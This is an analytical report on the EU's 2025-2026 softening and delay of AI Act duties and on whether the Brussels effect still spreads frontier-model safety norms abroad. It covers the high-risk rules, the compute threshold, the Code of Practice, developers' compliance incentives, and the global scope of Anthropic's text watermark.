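# The EU's regulatory retreat and its effect on global safety norms for frontier AI

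## What the EU delayed, dropped and kept

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts its binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most regulation of AI elsewhere. Part of the Act covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the Act's supporters expected it to shape conduct well beyond Europe, as the EU's privacy law had done.

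Between 2024 and 2026 the EU shifted its priority from writing AI rules to competitiveness. It postponed the AI Act's largest block of duties, softened some others and withdrew a companion proposal on liability. It kept the duties on developers of the most capable models, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Whether the retreat weakened safety norms elsewhere (the shared expectations about how frontier developers should handle severe risk) depends first on which parts of the law the EU changed.

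### The layers of the AI Act

The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans some practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, lists nine, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of online images to build facial-recognition databases. The next tier is high-risk systems, which are AI applications in sensitive uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must manage its risks, keep logs, check the quality of its data and arrange for human oversight. Lighter transparency duties apply to chatbots and generators of synthetic content. People must know that they are dealing with a machine, and AI-made images and text must be detectable by software as such. The Act places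 no obligations on other systems, which the Commission estimated to be 85% of all AI systems when it drafted the law, according to its published answers to companies' questions.

All of these rules concern AI systems, which are finished applications. The Act regulates general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter. Such a model is the trained component inside an application. It can do many tasks and go into many products, and it becomes a system once somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, and providers of a smaller group, called models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the severe risks their models pose.

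A model belongs to that group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act's preamble, on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* page, defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so the law uses training computation as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to qualify once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25).

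The 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, and can amend the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve. The definition covers the most advanced models at any given time, but the threshold stays fixed unless the Commission raises it, which it had not done by late July 2026. As training runs grow, more models cross the threshold, including some that are no longer among the most advanced.

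The model layer matters more for frontier safety than the others because the danger comes from what a model can do. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists risks such as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of human control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The high-risk list is based on intended use, so it would miss a model that can help design pathogens, because nobody markets a product for that purpose. A rule on the model also addresses the hazard once, before hundreds of companies build on the model. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, the duties apply whether the provider offers the model by itself or inside a product, and they include evaluating the model before it first reaches the market.

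The EU's rules for AI systems and its rules for general-purpose models can both apply to AI agents, which act on a computer or in the world with some independence. This is because the European Commission treats an agent as a system with a general-purpose model inside. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in classing it as a model with systemic risk. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules that cover an agent that sorts job applications, but not the rules for the model inside it.

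### The turn to competitiveness

The change in direction began within weeks of the Act entering into force. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, had reported on the single market earlier that year. The Polish Institute of International Affairs' *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation* traces a new economic policy to the two reports, because the Commission concluded from them that EU rules cost companies too much. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* press release also traces the policy to these reports. In October 2024 the heads of government told the EU institutions to act on both reports, and their Budapest declaration of 8 November called for a "simplification revolution".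 From February 2025 the Commission responded with ten "omnibus" packages to simplify existing law, on subjects from farming to defence.

The AI Liability Directive was the first AI proposal the EU dropped. The Commission had proposed it in September 2022 to help people who sue over harm done by AI, because they often cannot show what went wrong inside a system they have no access to. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In certain cases, they could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output, unless the defendant proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the member states.

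The proposal had never become law, so dropping it removed no existing duty. But the EU gave up a second way of enforcing care, through private lawsuits alongside the regulators. A revised Product Liability Directive partly fills this gap by treating software as a product and making producers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it doesn't help someone rejected by a biased hiring tool.

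The AI Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties on models followed on 2 August 2025. The duties on high-risk systems were due on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for those embedded in products. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act to allow more time, in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The accompanying announcement, *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025), presented the proposal as part of a drive to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% by the end of 2029, and by 35% for small and medium-sized firms. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) quoted the official line that "Simplification is not deregulation" and linked the move to pushback from large technology companies.

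The EU gave a practical reason for the delay. The high-risk duties are broadly worded, so companies rely on technical standards to learn, for example, what adequate accuracy means in a test. Those standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that were to supervise compliance. The final amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that keeping the original date would have risked a significant rise in costs. Even PISM, a critic, agrees that the standards were late and that this jeopardised the high-risk rules.

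Late standards justify delaying duties, but they do not explain why the EU also narrowed or softened some of them. The argument also did not apply to models, because their providers had a working compliance tool, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), in July 2025, a few weeks before their duties began. That difference probably helps explain which duties the EU kept.

The procedure drew criticism too. PISM objects that the Commission skipped a full impact assessment and the required public consultation, and revised key provisions before anyone had seen how they worked in practice. The Commission cites consultations with stakeholders throughout 2025. Both can be true, since asking companies about their difficulties differs from formally consulting on a draft law.

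Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release. A dispute over AI in regulated products then pushed talks with the Council, which represents the member states, past their expected end in late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved the text on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

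Parliament and the Council changed the Commission's plan before adopting it, mostly by tightening it. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties apply some months after it confirmed that standards were available, and at the latest 16 months behind schedule for stand-alone systems and 12 months for embedded ones. Parliament and the Council made those latest dates the fixed start dates, which gave companies certainty but ruled out an earlier start. They also shortened a grace period for marking AI-made content from six months to four, and added a ban on "nudification" apps after a scandal over sexual images from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. They loosened the rules for machinery, however, by amending a third existing law in addition to the two in the Commission's proposal, so that the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery.

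### What changed, layer by layer

The table groups the changes by the part of the law they affected. The last row covers the liability proposal, which was separate from the AI Act.

| Layer | Delayed | Dropped or softened | Unchanged | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | None | None | The eight original bans | New ban on sexual images of real people without consent and on child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026 |
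| High-risk systems | Stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027; systems embedded in products to 2 August 2028 | Direct coverage of machinery; breadth of the term "safety component"; some registration and paperwork | The list of sensitive uses; the core requirements | Fines for suppliers that withhold necessary information |
| Transparency duties | Marking of content from generators already on the market, to 2 December 2026 | Power to approve codes on marking by a formal act | Other disclosure duties, from 2 August 2026 | None |
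| General-purpose models | None | Power to give a code of practice "general validity" | The 10^25 presumption; every safety duty; the start of enforcement | None |
| Rules across layers | National test environments ("sandboxes"), to 2 August 2027 | Duty to ensure that staff understand AI | Supervision of models by the Commission | The AI Office's powers over AI systems |
| Liability | None | AI Liability Directive | Product liability | None |

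Most of the retreat is in the high-risk rules, and the delay will still have effects after the new dates pass. Systems already on the market when the duties start must comply only if their design later changes significantly, so the delay increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. A CV-sorting tool first sold in November 2027, including copies sold later, stays exempt as long as its design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Because AI products change often, the exemption may be short for many of them, but it gives companies a reason to launch before the start date and then change little.

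Some of the protections listed as dropped may survive in other laws. The AI Act will not apply directly to AI in machinery, but the Commission must add matching health and safety requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where a sector's own law already gives equal protection, so that the overlapping AI Act duties need not apply. How much protection survives depends on decisions the Commission has yet to take.

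The AI literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025, is a clearer case of softening. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but they don't have to reach a particular level. The Commission had wanted to go further and shift the task to governments.

The amended Act keeps its provisions on detecting and correcting bias in the data behind high-risk systems. PISM overstates the change when it says that these systems once had to be free of bias and now need only measures to limit it. The EU now also lets providers of other systems and models process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This raises a privacy question but does not lower any safety requirement.

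### The model layer in the adopted text

The Omnibus changes none of the safety duties on general-purpose models. Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act, which define models with systemic risk and set out model providers' duties, remain as they were in 2024, as do Articles 88 to 94, which cover the Commission's supervision of those providers. The timetable is also unchanged. The duties have applied since August 2025, enforcement became possible on 2 August 2026 as planned, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

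A few amendments make minor changes to this layer. The original law let the Commission approve a code of practice by a formal act and "give it a general validity within the Union", in the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Omnibus removes that power. The EU considers formal approval unnecessary because such codes have limited legal effect and give signatories no presumption of compliance. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, so the companies that signed the Code lose nothing. But the EU loses a possible way to give the Code more weight with developers that never signed it.

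Another amendment covers companies that supply a model for use in somebody else's high-risk system, such as a hiring tool. They must agree in writing with the system's builder on what information and technical access the builder will get, and the Omnibus attaches fines to this duty. The rule adds to some model developers' obligations to their customers but does not affect how they test for weapons risk or loss of control.

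The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, gained new powers, though over AI systems rather than models. It now has exclusive charge of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. It also supervises AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in several fields, including border control, the courts and finance. The AI Office can inspect the systems in its charge, demand access to them and impose fines.

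For a frontier developer, this means one supervisor for both its model and the products it builds on that model. These powers will have less effect at first, because the AI Office will have no high-risk duties to enforce until December 2027. Until then, it will mainly enforce the bans and the transparency rules. The amended Act provides for adequate resources for the office, but funding is not guaranteed because it is subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

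### Three levels of a safety norm

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how frontier developers should handle severe risk. It can exist in law, in companies' promises and in their actions, and evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

Developers are expected, for example, to check before release whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. In law, the AI Act obliges providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models and reduce such risks. Many developers also make promises in published safety frameworks, which set out how they assess severe risks and what they will do when a model passes set thresholds. Practice depends on whether the tests took place, how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and whether the release waited for the results. This is harder to observe than a law or a published framework, and outsiders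 often learn of it from the developer's own reports.

Law, enforcement and company practice can change independently. A company may rewrite its safety framework while the law stays the same, or keep testing out of habit or fear of scandal where no law requires it. A duty may be law for years before any authority enforces it.

The Omnibus directly changed only the law, and almost none of its changes affected the rules for AI models. If it weakened how developers in California or China handle severe risk, it must have done so indirectly. For instance, developers might have concluded that the Commission would not enforce the remaining rules, or other governments might have taken the delay as a reason to wait. PISM describes a similar mechanism, arguing that the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, weakens once the EU compromises its own laws. Evidence of whether this happened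 has to come from how companies and other governments behaved, not from the adopted text.

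## How EU rules spread abroad, and whether that works for frontier models

EU rules may affect what a Californian company sells in Brazil, where the EU has no authority, if the company finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere or if Brazil writes similar ones. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread the Brussels effect and set out the conditions for it. Most forecasts of the AI Act's influence abroad start from her theory, as does the worry that a weaker Act means weaker safety norms elsewhere.

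### Bradford's conditions

The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules to their operations worldwide, and de jure when other governments write similar rules. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) gives the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as the most celebrated digital example. Companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards globally, and it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil. The de facto effect can also lead to the de jure one. Multinational companies that have standardised on EU rules tend to oppose conflicting laws elsewhere, as Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* explained in 2022, and this puts pressure on legislators abroad to align.

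The de facto effect depends on five conditions:

- The market is large enough that companies would rather comply than leave.
- The regulator has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish breaches.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere. A company that already meets a tougher standard at home has nothing to change.
- The target of the rules cannot move away, which Bradford calls inelasticity. Investors can shift their money to another country, but European consumers stay in Europe, and a company that wants to sell to them has to do so under European rules.
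- The company cannot cheaply follow EU rules in the EU and weaker ones elsewhere, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. A manufacturer with one production line, for instance, would need a second line to make a non-compliant version.

The effect can fail if any one condition is not met. For example, a company that can cheaply make a separate version of its product for the EU will obey EU law there and ignore it elsewhere, however large the European market is.

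The AI Act's own legal reach is separate from the Brussels effect in Bradford's sense, and Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* counts it as a distinct kind of Brussels effect. The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and to AI systems whose output people use in the EU. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a single image generated in India and shared on European social media could therefore bring the provider within the law. When OpenAI tests a model because it sells that model in France, it is complying with the Act. Bradford's Brussels effect begins when customers in Japan get the same tested model, whether or not Japanese law requires the test.

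### How frontier developers fit the first four conditions

*Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence*, a 2025 analysis, finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was when the EU regulated e-commerce and social media.

Market size still favours the EU. It has about 450 million consumers, as well as businesses and public bodies that buy AI, and a developer that left would lose those customers to its rivals. *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Europe nonetheless struggles to discipline companies on which it depends. Three American firms hold roughly 70% of the European cloud market, and the EU spends an estimated €264 billion a year on American technology. That spending is equally a source of leverage for the EU, because American companies stand to lose it. Dependence does weaken the threat of exclusion,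 however. If the Commission ordered a leading model off the market, European firms that had built on it would suffer too, so developers may doubt that it would do so.

The EU has more legal power than it has the practical means to use. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists three main powers that the AI Office gained in August 2026: it can demand documents from developers, commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Using these powers takes people who can judge whether a developer tested its model properly, and qualified outside evaluators remain scarce, according to *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026). Slaughter and May add that the number of models above the Act's fixed computing threshold could grow beyond what the Commission can supervise.

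Strictness is harder to judge, because many developers had made similar promises before the EU required anything. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, and collects relevant passages for individual measures. A company that already follows most of the Code can comply easily, but the EU then has little effect on what it does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore treats the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may still shape expectations worldwide.

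AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) expected more from the Code, predicting that it would push developers towards measurably safer practices. The two views are compatible. A company can drop a voluntary promise when a rival gets ahead, but dropping a legal duty exposes it to a fine, so the Code may matter most when companies want to go back on their promises. The Code also adds more commitments for developers that had promised less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares companies' risk management with the Code, lists safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

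Another country could adopt stricter rules than the EU's even if the EU doesn't weaken its law. The AI Act generally leaves testing to developers. Slaughter and May point to growing calls for outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a country that required this would have a stricter testing rule than the EU.

The fourth condition, inelasticity, holds only in part. A developer cannot avoid the duties by moving its headquarters out of Europe, because they apply to any model it sells there. But it can stay in the European market and still withhold one model or launch a feature there some months late, as Slaughter and May expect some providers to do. A developer that delays a launch loses only a few months of European revenue and can sell the model elsewhere in the meantime, whereas a chemical company that stays out of Europe loses its European sales for as long as it stays out.

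### What researchers predicted before the turn

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) made the most detailed early forecast in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, working from the Commission's original proposal, before the Act had rules on general-purpose models. They expected both forms of the effect for parts of the proposal, and thought the de facto form particularly likely for high-risk systems sold by large American technology companies. An important part of their reasoning was what they called early forking. If a rule affects a basic feature that developers settle early on, a company that wants both a compliant and a non-compliant version has to split the project at that point and maintain the two in parallel, so it is often cheaper to sell the compliant version everywhere.

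Siegmann and Anderljung applied this reasoning product by product. Medical devices, some worker-management systems and certain legal technology looked like good candidates, but credit scoring and government systems did not because their markets are more regional. They were more tentative about foundation models, an earlier name for much of what the Act now calls general-purpose models. They suggested that developers might build EU requirements into a model so that their customers' products would comply by default, and that legislators might add specific duties, as legislators later did.

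Brookings expected the Act to have less influence abroad, because code is far easier to adapt to different markets than a production line. It expected more influence over AI on international platforms than over AI built on local data. LinkedIn's recommendation systems learn from a worldwide network of users, so the company would struggle to apply EU rules only to the European part. A firm that builds hiring software for particular employers already makes separate models for different jobs and languages, so it can apply the Act to the European ones alone. It might keep performance logs everywhere, since logging costs little once the code is written. But it would often skip human oversight and careful data cleaning, which cost much more, where no law required them.

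By this test, a frontier model looks more like LinkedIn than like the hiring software, because one model serves customers in many countries. Brookings examined AI in regulated products, AI in services such as hiring, and disclosure rules for chatbots and similar systems, but not general-purpose models.

The more confident forecasts concerned high-risk systems, and they remain untested because the EU has postponed the duties for those systems. If few companies apply the high-risk rules outside Europe in 2026, that will be little evidence that Siegmann and Anderljung were wrong. The duties for models took effect on time, but the early forecasts covered them least.

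Siegmann and Anderljung described several ways EU rules could influence laws abroad. Governments may copy the rules because they expect them to be good. The EU may promote its approach in international bodies or reward imitation through trade rules. Where companies already follow EU rules voluntarily, a similar national law adds little to their costs. They considered China more likely to follow the EU than the United States was, because China had often borrowed from EU law.

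According to Crum, Almada and Radu (2024) argue that the Act sets out to protect fundamental rights but relies on the much more limited template of product-safety law. That kind of law is better suited to harms that engineers can measure, such as brake failures, than to discrimination or many small intrusions on privacy that add up. Countries that copied the Act would copy this weakness too, and could help undermine the rights it is meant to protect. If Almada and Radu are right, a weaker Brussels effect would be partly good. Their objection applies less to frontier safety, because a pathogen or a cyberattack on a power grid is closer to the physical harms that product-safety law was made for, although the probabilities are much harder to estimate.

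*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025) also concludes that the Act is not well designed for export. It describes the Act as hard law built around softer technical standards, so a country that copied the text would still lack much of the detail. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* likewise argues that a law must be good to be influential as a model.

Crum's own objection is to the idea that the EU exports its rules. Crum expects the Act's influence to look more like experimentalist governance, in which governments facing the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch one another's results and copy selectively. One reason is that AI's risks are uncertain. Another is that companies may want regulation because it helps customers trust their products, so the EU is not simply imposing a burden that others avoid. The Act is also largely procedural and leaves much undecided,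 so other countries have less of a finished standard to adopt. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) took a similar view when the Act's duties for AI models began, arguing that the EU's rules still offered vital lessons to the many countries moving away from hard regulation.

Bradford's theory implies that weaker rules or enforcement will put less pressure on companies, so the rules will have less influence abroad. Crum's implies that other governments will also learn from the retreat. Late technical standards delayed the high-risk rules, so a government drafting its own law might decide to prepare the standards first, or not to write such rules at all.

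### Which safety measures travel with the model

A de facto effect for frontier models depends most on non-divisibility. A developer trains a large model at great expense and then serves it to customers around the world, but it may not apply every EU requirement everywhere it offers the model.

Christoph argues that the developer's choice affects its paperwork but not the model itself. The Code requires a report on each model, in which a compliance team describes how it tested the model, how it assessed the risks, and under what conditions red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour) took place. The team can prepare this report for Europe alone or in a form that regulators elsewhere can also use. On this account EU requirements will not spread automatically, so Christoph wants the AI Office to encourage reuse by prescribing a common format. Each evaluation summary would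 state which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they tried to draw out its abilities and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evaluation was good enough without repeating it. If every country designs its own template, the same team may have to prepare five reports. Christoph expects reuse mainly in countries that import AI, because those that want their own AI industry may prefer to build up domestic testing even if it costs more.

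By contrast, Mia Hoffman, a research fellow at CSET, told TechTarget that the EU's protections would also reach American consumers, because developers will probably release the same models in both markets. Slaughter and May explain that some compliance measures have to be applied to the model itself, and that serving a different model in each region often takes a prohibitive amount of computing power.

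Each argument is right about some of the Code's measures. The table sorts them by whether a developer could confine them to Europe.

| Kind of measure | Can a developer confine it to Europe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training, such as teaching a model to refuse requests for help with weapons | With difficulty | It changes the model, so a second version needs its own training and its own computers |
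| Protecting the model from theft | With difficulty | A thief can use a copy stolen anywhere |
| Assigning responsibility for severe risks within the company | With difficulty, though there is little reason to try | The same staff build the model for every market |
| Evaluation before release | The results no, the timing yes | The findings hold everywhere, but the model can go on sale elsewhere first |
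| Decisions on whether to go ahead | Development no, release yes | The developer trains the model once but can launch it market by market |
| Keeping the model's parameters private | With difficulty | Anyone can copy published parameters across a border |
| Filters and monitoring for misuse | Yes | They run around the model and can depend on the customer's location |
| Staged access and vetting of users | Yes | The developer controls each customer's access |
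| Model reports and incident reports | Yes | They go to the AI Office, and the Code does not require copies for other governments |

The "same model" argument is incomplete because a developer can launch a model elsewhere before finishing the tests that the Code requires. Suppose it launches in the United States in March, finishes the tests in May and launches in Europe in June. The model is identical in both markets, but European law has done nothing for the Americans who used it for two months before the tests were complete. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Code also asks companies to decide whether to proceed with development and use, as well as release. This narrows the gap, because a decision to halt training affects every market at once.

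Access controls are the easiest to limit to one region. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU* lists the kinds that EU guidance suggests, including staged access, vetted users, monitoring for misuse and offering a model only through an interface on the developer's own computers. A developer could apply any of these only to European customers, but it is doubtful that this would satisfy the AI Office for the gravest risks. Somebody outside Europe could use an unfiltered model to design a pathogen that spreads to Europe, so filtering only for European customers would do little to reduce the danger. The problem is worse for open models, because a licence can exclude European users but cannot stop the published parameters from reaching them.

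The AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content, which lies outside the Code, is a test of divisibility. Anthropic meets it with a text watermark in its Claude models. The company applies the watermark worldwide, including when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the scope is global because the company does not yet have a "durable way to scope it by region".

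The cost of a second model is probably not the only obstacle to regional versions. A language model often has several suitable candidates for the next word and picks one using a random number. Anthropic's watermark replaces that number with one derived from a secret key and the preceding words, which leaves a pattern that anyone with the key can detect. This does not require a separately trained model. A likelier difficulty is that text crosses borders. The Act covers systems whose output people use in the EU, and a customer's location does not determine where the text will end up. Another explanation, from Slaughter and May, is that Anthropic may be saving the computing power that regional versions would need.

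The watermark shows that an EU duty can change a frontier developer's product worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung had earlier seen only a modest chance that companies would label AI content outside Europe, and for a different reason, that removing the labels might look dishonest. The watermark is a weaker guide to safety measures, because Anthropic reports that it has a negligible effect on speed and no practical effect on quality, whereas a refusal or a delayed launch can lose customers. The rule also left room for different responses. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's watermarking focused mainly on images and audio. Anthropic is still evaluating other approaches, and if it finds a reliable way to limit the watermark by region, it could switch the watermark off outside Europe without any change in EU law.

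### The developer's decision

Two comparisons restate Bradford's conditions from the developer's side. The first determines whether the developer complies in the EU:

C < p × F + L

C is the extra cost of complying, p is the probability of a penalty if the developer does not comply, and F is the size of that penalty. L stands for the other losses that compliance avoids, such as customers who would leave a company in trouble with its regulator. The second comparison determines whether the developer extends the practice to the rest of the world:

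W < V

W is the cost of extending the practice, including any sales lost abroad, and V is the cost of keeping two versions. Market size raises F and L, a capable regulator raises p, and strict rules raise C. The harder a practice is to divide, the higher V is. Inelasticity determines whether the developer can instead stay out of Europe for a while at low cost.

A hypothetical developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, so the maximum fine of 3% is €600 million. Complying would cost an extra €50 million. The developer first puts the probability of a penalty at 20%, then lowers it to 5% after watching the EU soften other rules. For simplicity, L is zero.

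| | Penalty probability 20% | Penalty probability 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty (p × F) | €120 million | €30 million |
| Cost of complying (C) | €50 million | €50 million |
| Cheaper choice | Comply, by €70 million | Do not comply, by €20 million |

The developer complies only if the probability is above the break-even point of 50/600, or about 8.3%. A fall in the probability can therefore end compliance even if the duty and the maximum fine stay the same. At a 5% probability, the expected penalty is €30 million, but the developer would still comply if non-compliance put more than €20 million of other income at risk. It would also comply if it would spend €35 million of the €50 million on testing anyway, because the extra cost would then be €15 million, less than the expected penalty.

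Now suppose that extending the practice worldwide costs €10 million and keeping two versions costs €40 million. A developer that complies in Europe will then comply everywhere. But if it thinks ahead, it will include the €10 million when deciding whether to comply at all, which raises the total cost to €60 million and the break-even probability to 10%. Non-divisibility therefore spreads compliance abroad but makes the developer somewhat less likely to comply in the first place. And if the developer drops an indivisible practice because it no longer fears a fine, users outside Europe lose that practice too.

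This calculation uses the maximum fine, although regulators often impose less. If the developer expected a fine of €150 million, even a 20% chance of being fined would make the expected penalty only €30 million. But the calculation also omits the Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the EU market. For a company with €5 billion in annual European sales, a 1% chance of losing a year's sales is an expected loss of €50 million in revenue, as much as the whole programme costs.

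Compliance is also a matter of degree. A developer can write a thorough report about hasty tests, and has reason to if the AI Office can read the report more easily than check the tests. Signing the Code may also make a penalty less likely, but nobody knows by how much. The law firm Slaughter and May expects signatories to enjoy more goodwill, but finds it unclear whether the Commission would hold back after a serious incident.

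Developers' expectations are also linked. One large fine would raise p for all of them, and visible American pressure on the Commission could lower it. Crum notes that the US government's communication prominently features opposition to EU sanctions on technology companies. The calculation also leaves out a developer's own wish to avoid a catastrophe, and the possibility that another government requires the same practice, in which case the developer may keep it whatever the EU does.

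The Omnibus did not change model providers' safety duties or the maximum fine, so it could have changed only p and L in the first comparison, by changing what developers and their customers expect.

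## What developers of the most capable models must do

The AI Act sets out model developers' duties in a few short articles. These require a developer to evaluate its model and reduce severe risks, but do not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. Most of that detail is in the Code, which no developer has to sign. How much the surviving duties improve safety depends on how the law and the Code work together.

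### Duties on every general-purpose model

The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). This compute threshold is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk. Under the same rule of thumb used for the systemic-risk threshold, a model with 10 billion parameters passes 10^23 operations after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

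Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect when rights holders have reserved their works from data mining;
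- publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if anyone can download the parameters and read how the model is built and used. The exemption ends once a model counts as having systemic risk.

The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright help developers meet these duties. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes a standard form on which developers record details such as a model's architecture, data sources and energy use. They keep the form for at least ten years and have 14 days to answer requests from companies that build on the model. Under the copyright chapter, developers may not bypass paywalls when they collect training data, and they must obey robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated collectors should not access.

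### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* adds four duties for developers of the most capable models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders.

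Under *Article 111* (Future of Life Institute), the August 2027 deadline for older models applies to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter named these three as examples of the most advanced models in Europe. The late deadline matters little for frontier safety, because developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones that had to comply from the day of release.

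The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these extra duties at any time. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, compared that figure with the roughly 33 models that already exceeded the 10^25 threshold. The figures are not directly comparable because one company can own several models, but the drafters also worried that the threshold would cover too many models. They expected hundreds to exceed it within a few years and urged the Commission to raise it, or to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

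### What signing the Code changes

European standards bodies normally turn such general duties into technical detail, but that can take years. The AI Office instead appointed 13 independent experts, who wrote the Code in eleven months with comments from more than 1,000 participants. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance.

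Signing the Code gives a developer no new legal duties and simplifies its relationship with its regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and it promised not to treat them automatically as in breach if they needed time after signing to implement every measure. A developer that does not sign must prove compliance by "alternative adequate means", a phrase the Act does not define. The Commission expects such a developer to explain its own measures, for instance in a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's, and warns that the developer may get more requests for information and access to its models.

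Under the gap analysis, even companies that rejected the Code are measured against it. But the Code is voluntary, so the Commission cannot fine a company simply for departing from it. The Commission would have to show a breach of Article 55, whose standards, such as an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", leave room for argument. A developer that refuses to sign therefore faces more scrutiny and uncertainty, but also has more freedom to contest what the law requires.

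Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, but a revised version binds only companies that sign it. Drafters therefore have a reason to be cautious about making the Code stricter, because developers could refuse to sign and use the undefined alternative to the Code instead.

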